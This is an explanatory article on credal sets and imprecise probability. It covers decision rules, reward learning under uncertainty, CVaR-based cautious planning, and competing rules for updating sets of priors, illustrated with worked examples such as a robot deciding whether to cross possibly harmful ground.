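# Credal sets and robust posteriors in machine learning and reward learning

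## Sets of probabilities, learned rewards and cautious decisions

A credal set is a set of probability distributions, all of which a learner treats as possible. Standard Bayesian statistics uses a single distribution and updates it as data arrive. With a credal set, the learner keeps many distributions and draws only the conclusions that all of them support. The set is usually closed, meaning that it contains its boundary, and convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members.

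Machine learning uses the idea in two main ways. Some classifiers keep a credal set so that they can return several classes when the evidence is too weak to pick one. Reward learners, which infer what a person wants from that person's behaviour or feedback, keep a range of possible rewards and plan for the chance that the most likely one is wrong. The doubts behind both uses predate machine learning. George Boole objected in 1854 to putting a number on the strength of an expectation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) recounts.

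### Even odds and no idea

Suppose someone knows that a coin is fair, has seen it land heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and puts the probability of heads at 0.5. A stranger then produces a second coin, which could have any bias. Nothing favours heads over tails, so a person who must name one probability will say 0.5 again. The philosopher James M. Joyce distinguishes the balance of evidence, which is even for both coins, from its weight, which only the first coin has. A single probability for the next toss reflects only the balance. A credal set can also represent the difference in weight by assigning the set {0.5} to the first coin and the set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 to the second.

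Defenders of single probabilities can reasonably reply that a Bayesian model distinguishes the two coins by how much their probabilities change with evidence. If the model puts a uniform distribution over the unknown coin's bias, that coin's probability of heads starts at 0.5 and rises to 2/3 after one head, while the fair coin's stays at 0.5. But before any flips, a ticket that pays 1 on heads is worth 0.5 for either coin, so someone who maximises expected value has no reason to prefer a bet on the fair one.

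Many people do have that preference, and the economist Daniel Ellsberg built a famous problem around it in 1961. An urn holds 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in some unknown proportion. Many subjects would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single distribution fits both choices. Preferring red to blue requires red to be the more probable colour, and preferring "not red" to "not blue" requires it to be the less probable one. (Some later experiments found the pattern less common than its fame suggests.)

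The lower expectation of a quantity is its smallest expected value over the distributions in the credal set, and the upper expectation is its largest. In Ellsberg's urn, the probability of red is 1/3, and the probability of blue can be anywhere from 0 to 2/3. A bet that pays 1 on red therefore has a lower expectation of 1/3, and the same bet on blue has a lower expectation of 0. The lower expectation is 2/3 for "not red" and 1/3 for "not blue". Anyone who ranks bets by lower expectation therefore prefers red to blue and "not red" to "not blue", which are the choices Ellsberg described.

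Lower and upper expectations are easy to calculate when the set of probabilities is simple. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, uses a coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70. A ticket that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails has a lower expectation of 0.28 × 3 + 0.72 × 2 = 2.28 and an upper expectation of 0.70 × 3 + 0.30 × 2 = 2.70. Checking the two ends of the range is enough because the expected value is linear in the probability. With finitely many outcomes and linear constraints on the probabilities, either expectation can be found with a linear program, a standard and fast kind of optimisation.

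The gap between the two numbers can be wide even when there is plenty of evidence, so it does not measure how little evidence there is. For example, two equally reliable witnesses leave a wide interval if one says that a coin favours heads and the other says that it favours tails.

### Three ways to decide with a set

A decision-maker with one probability distribution picks the option with the highest expected value. This rule may not settle the choice when there is a set of distributions, because option A may beat option B under some of them and lose under others. Researchers have proposed several ways to choose between options in such cases.

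Maximin, often written Γ-maximin in decision theory, chooses the option whose lowest expected value over the set is highest. Maximality is more permissive and discards an option only if some other option has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. E-admissibility keeps an option if it has the highest expected value under at least one distribution in the set.

*Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2003) gives a small example in which the three rules disagree. The example has two possible states of the world, and the probability p of state 1 lies between 0.25 and 0.75.

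| Option | Pays in state 1 | Pays in state 2 | Lower to upper expectation | Maximin | Maximality | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 1 | 0 | 0.25 to 0.75 | rejects | keeps | keeps |
| g | 0 | 1 | 0.25 to 0.75 | rejects | keeps | keeps |
| h | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | chooses | keeps | rejects |

Maximin chooses h, the sure 0.4, because f and g could each be worth as little as 0.25. E-admissibility rejects h, which is never the best option because the better of f and g is worth at least 0.5 for every p. Maximality keeps h because f beats it only when p is above 0.4 and g beats it only when p is below 0.6, so neither beats it across the whole range.

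Part of the disagreement disappears if the decision-maker may randomise. Tossing a fair coin to choose between f and g has an expected value of 0.5 under every distribution in the set. This is always higher than the expected value of h, so maximality now also rules out h, and maximin selects the coin toss. In general, if the credal set is closed and every mixture of options is available, maximality and E-admissibility keep the same options.

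Which rule to use depends on what the answer is for. As the credal set shrinks, maximality and E-admissibility return the same number of options or fewer, so a user can judge from the length of the list how much the evidence has settled. Maximin usually returns one option even under complete ignorance. But a long list is little help to someone who has to act, and Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes (2024) point out that the rules that can return several options may return all of them. Maximin also has a theoretical defect, because it violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Schervish and colleagues note that this can make a decision-maker incoherent when choices come in sequence.

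The rules also differ in how much computation they need. For n options, Troffaes counts n² − n lower expectations for maximality and n somewhat larger linear programs for E-admissibility. A cruder rule, interval dominance, discards an option only if its upper expectation is below the lower expectation of some other option. It needs 2n calculations but tends to keep more options.

In classification, the options are labels. Suppose a classifier must label a tumour benign or malignant, and its credal set puts the probability of "benign" between 0.45 and 0.65. Neither label is more probable under every distribution, so under maximality the classifier returns both, which is called an indeterminate prediction. If more data narrow the range to between 0.55 and 0.65, it returns only "benign".

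### Learning a reward from behaviour

Reward learning takes its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, which trains systems to choose actions that lead to reward. The usual model is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that assigns a number to each action in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, in every state. Its return is the total reward it collects, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. The aim is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

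A cleaning robot may have to cross a room with a rug in the middle. The states are its positions, the actions are its moves, and the reward function determines whether driving over the rug is a harmless short cut or a serious error. Writing that function by hand for everything in a house is impractical. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts from a record of someone's behaviour and infers the reward function that the person was pursuing.

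Many reward functions explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal and so fits any behaviour. An early paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, therefore began by characterising the whole set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. This is an example of a feasible set, the set of all reward functions consistent with the feedback received. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) stress in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even unlimited data would not in general shrink this set to a single reward function. Real demonstrations are also few.

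People also slip. A learner that assumed perfect behaviour would have to rule out the true reward for good after one bad move. The standard remedy is the Boltzmann model, in which the demonstrator favours better actions without always taking the best:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)), where the sum runs over all actions a′ available in state s.

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return under reward function R from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The coefficient β measures how rational the demonstrator is. At β = 0 the demonstrator picks actions at random, and when β is large the demonstrator almost always picks the best one. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) cites several studies in which the model predicted human actions well, though the modeller still has to supply β.

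Bayes' theorem then gives the reward posterior, in which each reward function's probability is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it gave to what the person did. Suppose the robot's owner steers it around the rug. If the rug is harmless, going across has a Q-value of 2 and going around has 1. If the rug is delicate, going across has −1 and going around has 1. With β = 1, an owner with a harmless rug goes around 27% of the time, and an owner with a delicate one does so 88% of the time. From even prior odds, one demonstration raises the probability that the rug is delicate to about 0.77. With β = 5 the same demonstration raises it to 0.99, and with β = 0.2 only to 0.57, so the posterior depends as much on the β assumed for the person as on the observation.

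Where there are no demonstrations, the posterior relies on the prior. Bajgar and colleagues tested their method on 64-cell grids with five demonstrations of five steps each, so the expert data covered at most 25 of the 64 cells.

A reward posterior is a single distribution, so it has the same problem as the stranger's coin. A probability of 0.5 that the rug is delicate may rest on a lot of evidence or on none. A feasible set does not assign probabilities to its reward functions, but the set of all distributions over them is a credal set. Maximin over this credal set amounts to planning for the worst reward function in the feasible set, because a policy's average value across reward functions cannot be lower than its value under the worst one.

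### The bad tail

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is a compromise between planning for the worst reward, which can make a robot too cautious to act, and planning for the average reward, which can make it reckless. Let τ be a share of outcomes, such as 10%. A policy's value at risk is the highest return within its worst share τ of outcomes, and its CVaR is the average return within that share. CVaR equals the ordinary mean at τ = 1 and approaches the worst case as τ approaches zero.

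If a learner draws 20 equally probable reward functions from its reward posterior and τ = 0.1, the tail consists of each policy's two lowest returns. A careful policy returns 4 and 5 under the worst two reward functions and 10 under each of the rest. A daring policy returns −100 and 5 under the worst two and 20 under each of the rest. Both have a value at risk of 5, and the daring policy has the higher mean, 13.25 against 9.45. Only CVaR shows the possible catastrophe, at 4.5 for the careful policy and −47.5 for the daring one. Value at risk depends only on where the tail begins, so it would still be 5 if the −100 were −1,000,000.

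Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, identified two further problems with value at risk. The value at risk of two combined portfolios can exceed the sum of their separate values, and the measure is hard to optimise because it can have many local optima. CVaR avoids both problems when losses depend on the decision in a suitably regular way. Rockafellar and Uryasev work with losses rather than returns and label the level by the share outside the tail, so their 0.95 is τ = 0.05. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) label it the same way in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, which brought CVaR to the planning of policies under an uncertain reward. CVaR is also a worst-case expectation over a particular set of distributions, so it is closely related to maximin.

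This kind of caution lowers expected performance, and sometimes it barely improves the worst cases. In their grid tests, Bajgar and colleagues compared policies that maximise the posterior mean with policies that maximise CVaR at τ = 0.1, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the best possible under the true reward. With their own approximate posterior, switching to CVaR raised the average over the worst tenth of rewards from 49.0 to 49.7, well within the margin of error, and cut the posterior mean from 106.4 to 89.6. With a slower and more accurate sampling method, the worst-tenth average rose from 59.9 to 62.1, while the mean fell from 112.1 to 107.7. Cautious policies rely on the tail of the posterior, which is hard to approximate, and they can be only as good as that approximation.

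### Ignorance and chance

Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge and can be reduced with data, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the process itself and cannot. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) illustrates the difference with an automated taxi. At the start of the day, it is uncertain which roads are busy, but the navigation system learns this as the taxi drives. Traffic lights keep causing random delays no matter how long it drives.

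The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model. A coin toss normally counts as chance, but someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict it better than chance, as *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes. Machine-learning researchers also define each term with several different formulas. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) calls the resulting literature incoherent and argues that two concepts cannot cover all the quantities that researchers want to measure. Credal sets have the same problem. If only two models remain possible, each certain of a different answer, epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum when measured by the models' disagreement but close to zero when measured by how many models remain, as the position paper *Position* (2025) points out.

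The distinction still matters for a reward learner, because caution about the reward and caution about chance outcomes can lead to opposite actions. Suppose a cleaning robot can take one of two routes. The stairs bring a return of 10 with probability 0.9 and a fall worth −10 with probability 0.1, and everyone agrees on those values. The rug involves no chance, but it is worth 9 if it is harmless and −10 if it is delicate, and the reward posterior assigns probability 0.1 to "delicate". Both agents below use CVaR with τ = 0.1.

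An agent that is cautious about the reward works out the expected return under each possible reward function, then looks at the worst tenth of those returns. It values the stairs at 8 and the rug at −10, so it takes the stairs. An agent that treats the rug as harmless and guards only against bad luck values the stairs at −10 and the rug at 9, so it drives over the rug. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies CVaR as the first agent does, but to beliefs about which decision process the agent is in. Rigter and colleagues apply it to the total return, which includes both sources of uncertainty, and remark that most earlier work guarded against only one of them. Their uncertainty is about how the environment behaves rather than about the reward, but the same calculation applies to both.

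All of these rules take the set, or the posterior, as given. Bayes' theorem determines how to update a single distribution on new evidence. A learner with a set must also choose which distributions to keep, because they may have predicted the evidence very differently. Suppose one distribution gave the evidence a probability of 0.9 and another gave it 0.001. The learner can condition both on the evidence and keep both, which preserves its caution but may leave it unable to learn much. Or it can drop the poor predictor and learn faster, at the risk of discarding the truth. Every system that keeps a set makes this choice, explicitly or implicitly.

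## 1967 to 1993: three rules for updating a set of probabilities

Suppose a delivery robot must get past a patch of red ground that may be harmful to cross. Its credal set contains every prior that puts the probability of harm, h, between 0.1 and 0.6. A shortcut over the red ground pays +1 if the ground is harmless and −9 if it is harmful, while a detour pays 0. The shortcut has an expected value of 1 − 10h, so it beats the detour only when h is below 0.1. At the start, the shortcut's lower expectation is −5, reached at h = 0.6, so a robot using maximin takes the detour.

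The robot then watches a person cross the red ground. People do this with probability 0.1 if the ground is harmful and 0.7 if it is harmless, so the crossing makes harm less likely whichever prior is right. Whether the robot should now follow depends on how it updates its set of probabilities. Statisticians and economists proposed three rules for this update between 1967 and 1993, and each rule leads to a different answer in this case.

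### Keeping every prior

Full Bayesian updating conditions every distribution in the set on the evidence and keeps them all. If B is the evidence and A is the event of interest, the new bounds are

lower P(A | B) = min [P(A and B) / P(B)]

upper P(A | B) = max [P(A and B) / P(B)]

where the minimum and maximum run over every P in the credal set that gives B a positive probability. The statistician Peter Walley, whose 1991 theory of imprecise probabilities relies on this rule, called it the generalized Bayes rule.

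Under a prior p for harm, "harmful and crossed" has probability 0.1p and "harmless and crossed" has probability 0.7(1 − p). After the crossing, the probability of harm is therefore 0.1p / (0.1p + 0.7(1 − p)). The prior of 0.1 gives 0.01/0.64, or 0.016, and the prior of 0.6 gives 0.06/0.34, or 0.176. At 0.176 the shortcut is worth −0.76, so the detour is still the maximin choice.

But if a second person crosses, deciding independently of the first, the highest probability of harm falls to 0.03 and the shortcut is worth at least 0.70. This works only because the original range of priors stopped at 0.6. If the robot had started from complete ignorance, with every prior from 0 to 1, the range would still run from 0 to 1 after a thousand crossings, because updating leaves a prior of 1 for harm unchanged.

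The main argument for the rule is that it keeps judgements made before and after the evidence consistent. Pires (2002), in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, states this as a requirement on an agent comparing an action with a sure amount y. If the agent is indifferent between them once B has happened, then before finding out about B, the agent should also be indifferent between y and a contract that gives the action's payoff if B happens and y if it does not. Pires proves that full Bayesian updating is the only rule that meets this requirement for agents who decide by maximin and whose priors all give B a positive probability. She concedes that the rule is extreme, since it keeps priors that gave the evidence a very low probability. But she argues that someone cautious enough to use maximin would not reject a distribution without being sure that it was wrong.

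### Keeping the best predictors

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, who had put maximin over sets of priors on an axiomatic footing in 1989, studied a very different rule in 1993. Maximum-likelihood updating first reduces the set to the distributions that gave the evidence the highest probability, and then conditions those:

keep P only if P(B) = max P′(B), where P′ runs over the whole set.

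A prior p gives the crossing a probability of 0.7 − 0.6p, which is 0.64 for the prior of 0.1 and 0.34 for the prior of 0.6. The robot therefore keeps only the prior of 0.1. Harm now has a single probability, 0.016, so the shortcut is worth 0.84 and the robot takes it.

This breaks Pires's requirement. After the crossing, the robot values the shortcut at 0.84. Beforehand, the lower expectation is only about 0.30 for a contract that pays the shortcut's outcome if someone crosses and 0.84 if nobody does, because the prior of 0.6 is still in the set.

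Pires summarises Gilboa and Schmeidler's own reasoning for the rule. To compare two actions after B, the agent imagines that either one would have brought the best possible prize if B had not happened, and then applies the original preferences. A pessimist making this comparison focuses on the distributions that put the least weight on the prize, which are those that put the most weight on B. The rule therefore suits an agent who is disappointed that B happened.

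Augustin and Schollmeyer (2021), in *On Focusing, Soft and Strong Revision of Choquet Capacities*, call the same way of updating very optimistic because it discards every distribution that is not maximally plausible given the data. Neither label fits the red ground well, because the rule exaggerates the evidence in either direction. After a crossing, it keeps the prior with the lowest probability of harm. Had the person walked around the red ground instead, it would have kept the prior of 0.6 and raised the probability of harm to 0.82. Statisticians have long done something similar in empirical Bayes, where they choose the prior that best fits the data.

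### Dempster's rule

The oldest of the three rules comes from Dempster (1967), who started with an ordinary probability distribution on one space and a mapping from each point in that space to a set of outcomes in another. This assigns probabilities to sets of outcomes, so the probability of a single outcome has only upper and lower bounds.

*Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) analyses in detail an example from the statistician Andrew Gelman that shows how Dempster's rule works. Someone tosses a fair coin, and a boxer fights a wrestler. Nobody knows anything about the fighters' chances, so the model puts probability 1/2 on the set "heads, and either fighter wins" and 1/2 on "tails, and either fighter wins". A witness then reports that the two results matched, meaning heads and a win for the boxer, or tails and a win for the wrestler. Dempster's rule cuts each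 set down to the part that agrees with the report, drops any set with nothing left, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. This leaves probability 1/2 on "heads, boxer" and 1/2 on "tails, wrestler". The boxer's chance of having won, which could be anything from 0 to 1 before the report, is now exactly 1/2.

In terms of bounds, the rule is

upper P(A | B) = max P(A and B) / max P(B)

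and the lower probability of A is 1 minus the upper probability of "not A". Full Bayesian updating takes the maximum of a ratio, whereas Dempster's rule takes the ratio of two maxima.

Glenn Shafer turned Dempster's idea into a general theory of evidence in a 1976 book. In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, Shafer (2016) credits the book with launching what became Dempster–Shafer theory. The theory's lower probabilities, called belief functions, measure how strongly the evidence supports an event. Shafer did not want people to read them as bounds on a true probability. Augustin and Schollmeyer quote his 1990 warning that making up such bounds and combining them by Dempster's rule will probably give misleading results.

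Conditioning is a special case of Dempster's rule, which combines separate bodies of evidence and requires them to be independent. In an example from Black (2013), *Is Shafer General Bayes?*, two experimenters each put the probability of heads at 0.25, and the rule combines their reports into a probability of 0.1. This may be reasonable if their evidence was entirely separate, but it is unacceptable if they were looking at much the same evidence, which Black thinks is more common.

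### Why the formulas disagree on red ground

For the red ground, the largest probability of "harmful and crossed" is 0.06, and the largest probability of a crossing is 0.64. Dempster's formula gives an upper probability of harm of 0.06/0.64, or 0.094. The largest probability of "harmless and crossed" is 0.63, so the lower probability of harm is 1 − 0.63/0.64, or 0.016. The shortcut's worst-case value is about 0.06, which is barely enough for the robot to take it.

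Maximum-likelihood updating gave the single value 0.016. The two rules differ because Dempster's formula divides 0.06, which comes from the prior of 0.6, by 0.64, which comes from the prior of 0.1. No prior in the set produces both numbers. Bayes' theorem updates each prior separately, taking 0.6 to 0.176 and 0.1 to 0.016.

Gilboa and Schmeidler found conditions under which this mismatch cannot arise and the two rules coincide. Grove and Halpern (2009), in *Updating Sets of Probabilities*, list them. The set must be convex. It must contain every distribution that respects its lower probabilities. And those lower probabilities must satisfy

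lower P(A or B) + lower P(A and B) ≥ lower P(A) + lower P(B)

for all events A and B, a property called two-monotonicity. Augustin and Schollmeyer explain why this is enough. When one event lies inside another, as "A and B" lies inside B, a set of this kind always contains a single distribution that gives both events their highest probability. The top and bottom of Dempster's fraction then come from the same place.

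The red-ground set is convex but fails the second condition. In every distribution in the set, people cross harmful ground 10% of the time, and bounds on the probabilities of events cannot express that. For example, one distribution gives harm a probability of 0.22 and has people crossing harmful ground 27% of the time and harmless ground 74% of the time. It satisfies the bounds for every event but contradicts what the robot knows about people, and it gives harm a probability of 0.094 after a crossing. Dempster's formula uses only the bounds, so it does not rule out such distributions. Maximum-likelihood updating would give exactly Dempster's answer if the set were enlarged to include every distribution within the bounds.

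The loss of information is general. Black compares two experiments. In one, someone twice flips a coin whose probability of heads is at least 0.5. In the other, someone twice flips a coin that is either fair or two-headed, with unknown odds. The two credal sets differ, but they have the same lower and upper probability for every event. Some bets lose on average under every distribution in the second set but win on average under some distributions in the first.

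### Between the extremes

A learner can also drop only the distributions that predicted the evidence badly. The likelihood cut, which Cattaneo, in *A Continuous Updating Rule for Imprecise Probabilities*, defines and studies, does this with a threshold α between 0 and 1:

keep P only if P(B) ≥ α × max P′(B), then condition what is left.

When α is close to 0, the cut keeps every distribution that gave the evidence a positive probability, which is full Bayesian updating. At α = 1, it keeps only the distributions that gave the evidence the highest probability, which is maximum-likelihood updating.

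With α = 0.8, a prior for the red ground is kept only if it gave the crossing a probability of at least 0.8 × 0.64, or 0.512. The priors from 0.1 to 0.313 meet this threshold. After the crossing, they give harm a probability between 0.016 and 0.061, so the robot takes the shortcut.

| Rule | Priors kept | Probability of harm after the crossing | Shortcut's worth at worst | Maximin takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
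| Full Bayesian | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.016 to 0.176 | −0.76 | detour |
| Dempster's formula | uses bounds only | 0.016 to 0.094 | 0.06 | shortcut |
| Likelihood cut, α = 0.8 | 0.1 to 0.313 | 0.016 to 0.061 | 0.39 | shortcut |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.84 | shortcut |

Any α up to 0.53 would have dropped no priors, because the prior that gave the crossing the lowest probability still gave it 53% of the highest prior's figure. The robot switches from the detour to the shortcut when α reaches about 0.68. The definition of the cut doesn't determine which side of 0.68 is right, so whoever sets α decides how cautious the robot will be.

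Cattaneo recommends the cut mainly because full Bayesian updating can jump when the model changes only slightly. He considers ten trials that can each succeed or fail, with a set of priors that covers almost any expected success rate. Seven of the first nine trials are reported as successes. If the reports are always correct, full Bayesian updating gives a lower bound of 0.7 on the probability that the tenth trial succeeds. If each report has any chance of being wrong, even one in a billion, the lower bound drops to 0. This happens because the set includes priors under which success is so unlikely that seven reporting errors are more probable than seven successes. Those priors gave the data a minute probability, but they still determine the bound under full Bayesian updating.

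A cut at α = 0.01 removes the jump while dropping only distributions that gave the data less than a hundredth of the probability that the best one did. The lower bound is then 0.701 with perfect reports, 0.704 with a 1% error rate and 0.727 with a 10% error rate. A cut also allows the robot to learn from complete ignorance. If it had started with every prior from 0 to 1, a cut at 0.8 would have left harm between 0 and 0.042 after one crossing. Researchers have since applied the same kind of cut to trained models.

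The rules also differ in how much computation they need. Full Bayesian updating of the red-ground set needs only the two end priors, but in larger problems each bound means optimising a ratio over the whole set, and the set does not get simpler over time. Maximum-likelihood updating needs one search for the best predictor, which often leaves a single distribution. The cut needs the same search, followed by an optimisation over the distributions that remain. Black points out that belief functions generally need exponentially more computation than ordinary probabilities, because they assign a number to every subset of outcomes instead of to every outcome.

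### When evidence widens the interval

Full Bayesian updating can also cause dilation, in which a probability interval grows wider whatever the learner observes. In the example of the fight and the coin, heads has a probability of exactly 0.5 before the witness speaks. Let π be the boxer's unknown chance of winning, and suppose that the fight does not depend on the coin. Bayes' theorem then gives heads a probability of π if the witness reports a match and 1 − π if the witness reports a mismatch. Since π can be anything from 0 to 1, the probability of heads ranges from 0 to 1 after either report.

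Each individual distribution updates in the ordinary way. With π = 0.9, the probability of heads rises to 0.9 after a match and falls to 0.1 after a mismatch, and the two average out to the original 0.5. With π = 0.2, it falls after a match and rises after a mismatch. The interval widens because the same report raises the probability of heads under some distributions in the set and lowers it under others.

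Dilation can lead a maximin agent to reverse its own plans as information comes in. A ticket that pays 1 on heads has a lower expectation of 0.5 before the report and 0 after it, whichever report arrives, so an agent who would have refused to sell the ticket for 0.4 will now sell it for 0.01. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) prevents such reversals by updating only a subset of the priors, chosen separately for each decision problem.

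Gong and Meng argue that whether the widening is a mistake depends on how the witness knew the two events matched. If the witness saw both events and they happened to match, ignorance about the fight carries over to the coin, and the wide interval is a reasonable answer. If the witness instead knew that the coin decides the fight, the boxer's chance should be 1/2, which is the answer Dempster's rule gives. Each rule therefore depends on an assumption about how the evidence came about, which users adopt even if they haven't thought about it.

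### Sure loss

Dempster's rule never dilates the coin's probability, but it can go wrong in a worse way in the three prisoners problem. Prisoners A, B and C await execution, and the authorities have picked one at random for parole. A asks the guard to name one of the other two who will die, and he truthfully names B. If A is the one with parole, the guard could have named either B or C, and nobody knows how he chooses. Let δ be the probability that he names B in that case. Given his answer, A's chance of survival is δ/(1 + δ), which lies between 0 and 1/2.

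Full Bayesian updating returns that whole interval, from 0 to 1/2. It would return the same interval if the guard named C, so A's chance dilates from exactly 1/3 to that interval whichever prisoner he names. Dempster's rule gives exactly 1/2. Maximum-likelihood updating also gives 1/2, because it keeps only the value of δ that makes the guard's answer most likely, which is δ = 1, where he always names B when he can. If the guard names C, both rules assume instead that he always names C when he can, and they again give 1/2, so A's chance rises from 1/3 to 1/2 whatever the guard says.

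A bookmaker can exploit this. Before the guard speaks, A puts the probability of dying at 2/3, so A willingly pays 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if A dies. Afterwards A puts the probability of living at 1/2, so A willingly pays 0.45 for a ticket that pays 1 if A lives. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so A spends 1.05 to get back 1. Gong and Meng say that a rule incurs sure loss when, as here, every possible result moves an event's probability interval entirely above where it began, or every possible result moves it entirely below.

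They prove that full Bayesian updating never does this. Some distribution in the set gives the event its lowest prior probability. That prior is a weighted average of the distribution's conditional probabilities given each possible result, so at least one of them is no higher than the prior. The updated lower bound for that result therefore can't be higher than the prior either. The same argument shows that full Bayesian updating never causes what they call contraction, where an interval narrows from both sides whatever the result. Dempster's rule did contract the interval for the boxer's chances.

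But Gong and Meng show that, for sets with two-monotone lower probabilities, the intervals from full Bayesian updating always contain those from Dempster's rule, and that full Bayesian updating dilates every event that Dempster's rule dilates. They also prove that full Bayesian updating can never narrow an interval that starts as [0, 1], provided that every distribution in the set gives the evidence at least some fixed probability above zero. None of the rules they study both avoids sure loss and can learn from complete ignorance, although both look like basic requirements.

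They regard dilation as the bigger worry for someone who treats the interval as an estimate, since data should tighten estimates. Sure loss is intolerable for someone who treats the bounds as betting prices. In some problems the choice of rule hardly matters. For example, in the version of the Monty Hall problem with prisoners instead of doors, suppose A may swap fates with C after hearing that B will die. All three rules recommend the swap, because A's chance of survival is at most 1/2 and C's is at least 1/2. The red ground example produces neither dilation nor sure loss, since a crossing lowers the probability of harm and a detour raises it under all three rules, but the choice of rule still changes what the robot does.

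### What the axioms favour

Grove and Halpern tried to settle the matter by listing properties that any update should have. For single distributions, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen had shown that two properties are enough to rule out every update except ordinary conditioning: after learning B, the learner must give B probability 1, and describing the same situation in finer detail must not change the answer.

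For sets, these two properties rule out very little. A learner can satisfy both by discarding the old set and adopting every distribution that gives B probability 1. Grove and Halpern therefore add five more postulates, and full Bayesian updating is the only rule that satisfies all seven. Maximum-likelihood updating fails two of them.

One requirement is that learning B and then C must give the same result as learning both at once, so order does not matter. Maximum-likelihood updating can violate it. On the red ground, suppose one person crosses and another walks around. If the crossing comes first, maximum-likelihood updating selects the prior of 0.1, and the probability of harm becomes 0.05. If the detour comes first, it selects the prior of 0.6, and the probability becomes 0.39. The robot therefore takes the shortcut in the first case and refuses it in the second, on the same evidence.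 Full Bayesian updating gives a range of 0.05 to 0.39 in either order.

The likelihood cut's result also depends on the order in which the evidence arrives. Cattaneo fixes this by storing each distribution's cumulative likelihood along with the set and applying the threshold to that likelihood. Full Bayesian updating becomes order-dependent too if the learner stores only the lower probabilities and not the set itself.

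The other postulate that maximum-likelihood updating fails requires that updating a set be the same as updating each member separately and collecting the results. Whether a distribution stays in the set therefore cannot depend on how well the others predicted the evidence. Anyone who favours discarding poor predictors denies this, so the postulate assumes much of what it is supposed to support. Grove and Halpern call their list of postulates less compelling than van Fraassen's, single out the sixth as particularly strong, and expect maximum-likelihood updating to be appropriate in some circumstances.

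### One observation

The case for discarding a distribution is strongest when it has failed badly. Hill (2021) opens with a remark that the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs made in August 2007, when he said the bank was seeing 25-standard-deviation moves several days in a row. If a model assigns such days almost no probability, there is little reason to let it keep setting the lower bound for next week. Hill develops a more general rule that includes full Bayesian and maximum-likelihood updating as special cases and avoids the trouble both have with complete ignorance.

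By contrast, the best prior predicted a single crossing of red ground less than twice as well as the worst one, but maximum-likelihood updating still discards the worst one. A robot that takes the shortcut loses 0.76 on average if the prior of 0.6 was right, and a robot that takes the detour gives up 0.84 if the prior of 0.1 was right. The two mistakes are therefore about equally bad on average, though only the shortcut can end in a payoff of −9.

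Discarding priors is more dangerous when the robot starts from ignorance. If the set contains every prior from 0 to 1, maximum-likelihood updating responds to one crossing by keeping only the prior that gives harm a probability of zero. The robot is then certain, and no number of later detours can change that unless it goes back to the original set. Augustin and Schollmeyer call this kind of revision overfitting. Gong and Meng make the same charge against full Bayesian updating, because its extreme values in the prisoner problem come from assuming a different guard for each answer.

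A Bayesian would weight the priors rather than keep or discard them. With equal weight on every prior from 0.1 to 0.6, the probability of harm after the crossing is 0.07, and the robot takes the shortcut. This answer is sensible if equal weights are, but the weighting replaces the credal set with a single prior of 0.35, and the robot kept a set because nobody could justify a single number.

The choice of rule also depends on what the priors describe. Augustin and Schollmeyer distinguish focusing, which applies fixed general knowledge to the case at hand, from revision, which changes the general knowledge. If the range from 0.1 to 0.6 comes from surveys of how much red ground is harmful across many sites, one person's walk is a good reason to think differently about this patch, but not to discard the surveys. This is a case for focusing, which leads to full Bayesian updating. If the range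 is only a rough guess about a single patch, there is less general knowledge to preserve, and a cut with a low α seems reasonable.

A distribution's past accuracy is also a guide only to things that stay the same. Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, imagine a series of urns, each with five balls that are black or white. One ball has the same colour in every urn. For each urn, a new administrator who knows nothing of earlier urns or draws chooses the other four and must include at least one of each colour. Many draws can reveal the colour of the fixed ball, but they don't help predict what the next administrator will choose, so a distribution that predicted the last ten urns badly may still be right about the eleventh.

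## 1996 to 2012: classifiers that update every prior

Full Bayesian updating keeps every prior, so data make no difference if it starts from complete ignorance. A classifier that began with every possible prior would return every class, however much data it had. In 1996 Peter Walley published the imprecise Dirichlet model, a smaller set of priors that avoids this problem. Its priors still start from complete ignorance about the next observation, but its probability intervals narrow as data arrive. Many later classifiers based on credal sets use it.

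### The imprecise Dirichlet model

A Dirichlet distribution is a standard prior for unknown proportions, such as the shares of the colours in a bag of marbles. Using one has the same effect as adding s imaginary observations to the data, with a share t of them in the category of interest. If n of N real observations fall in that category, the probability that the next one does is

(n + st) / (N + s).

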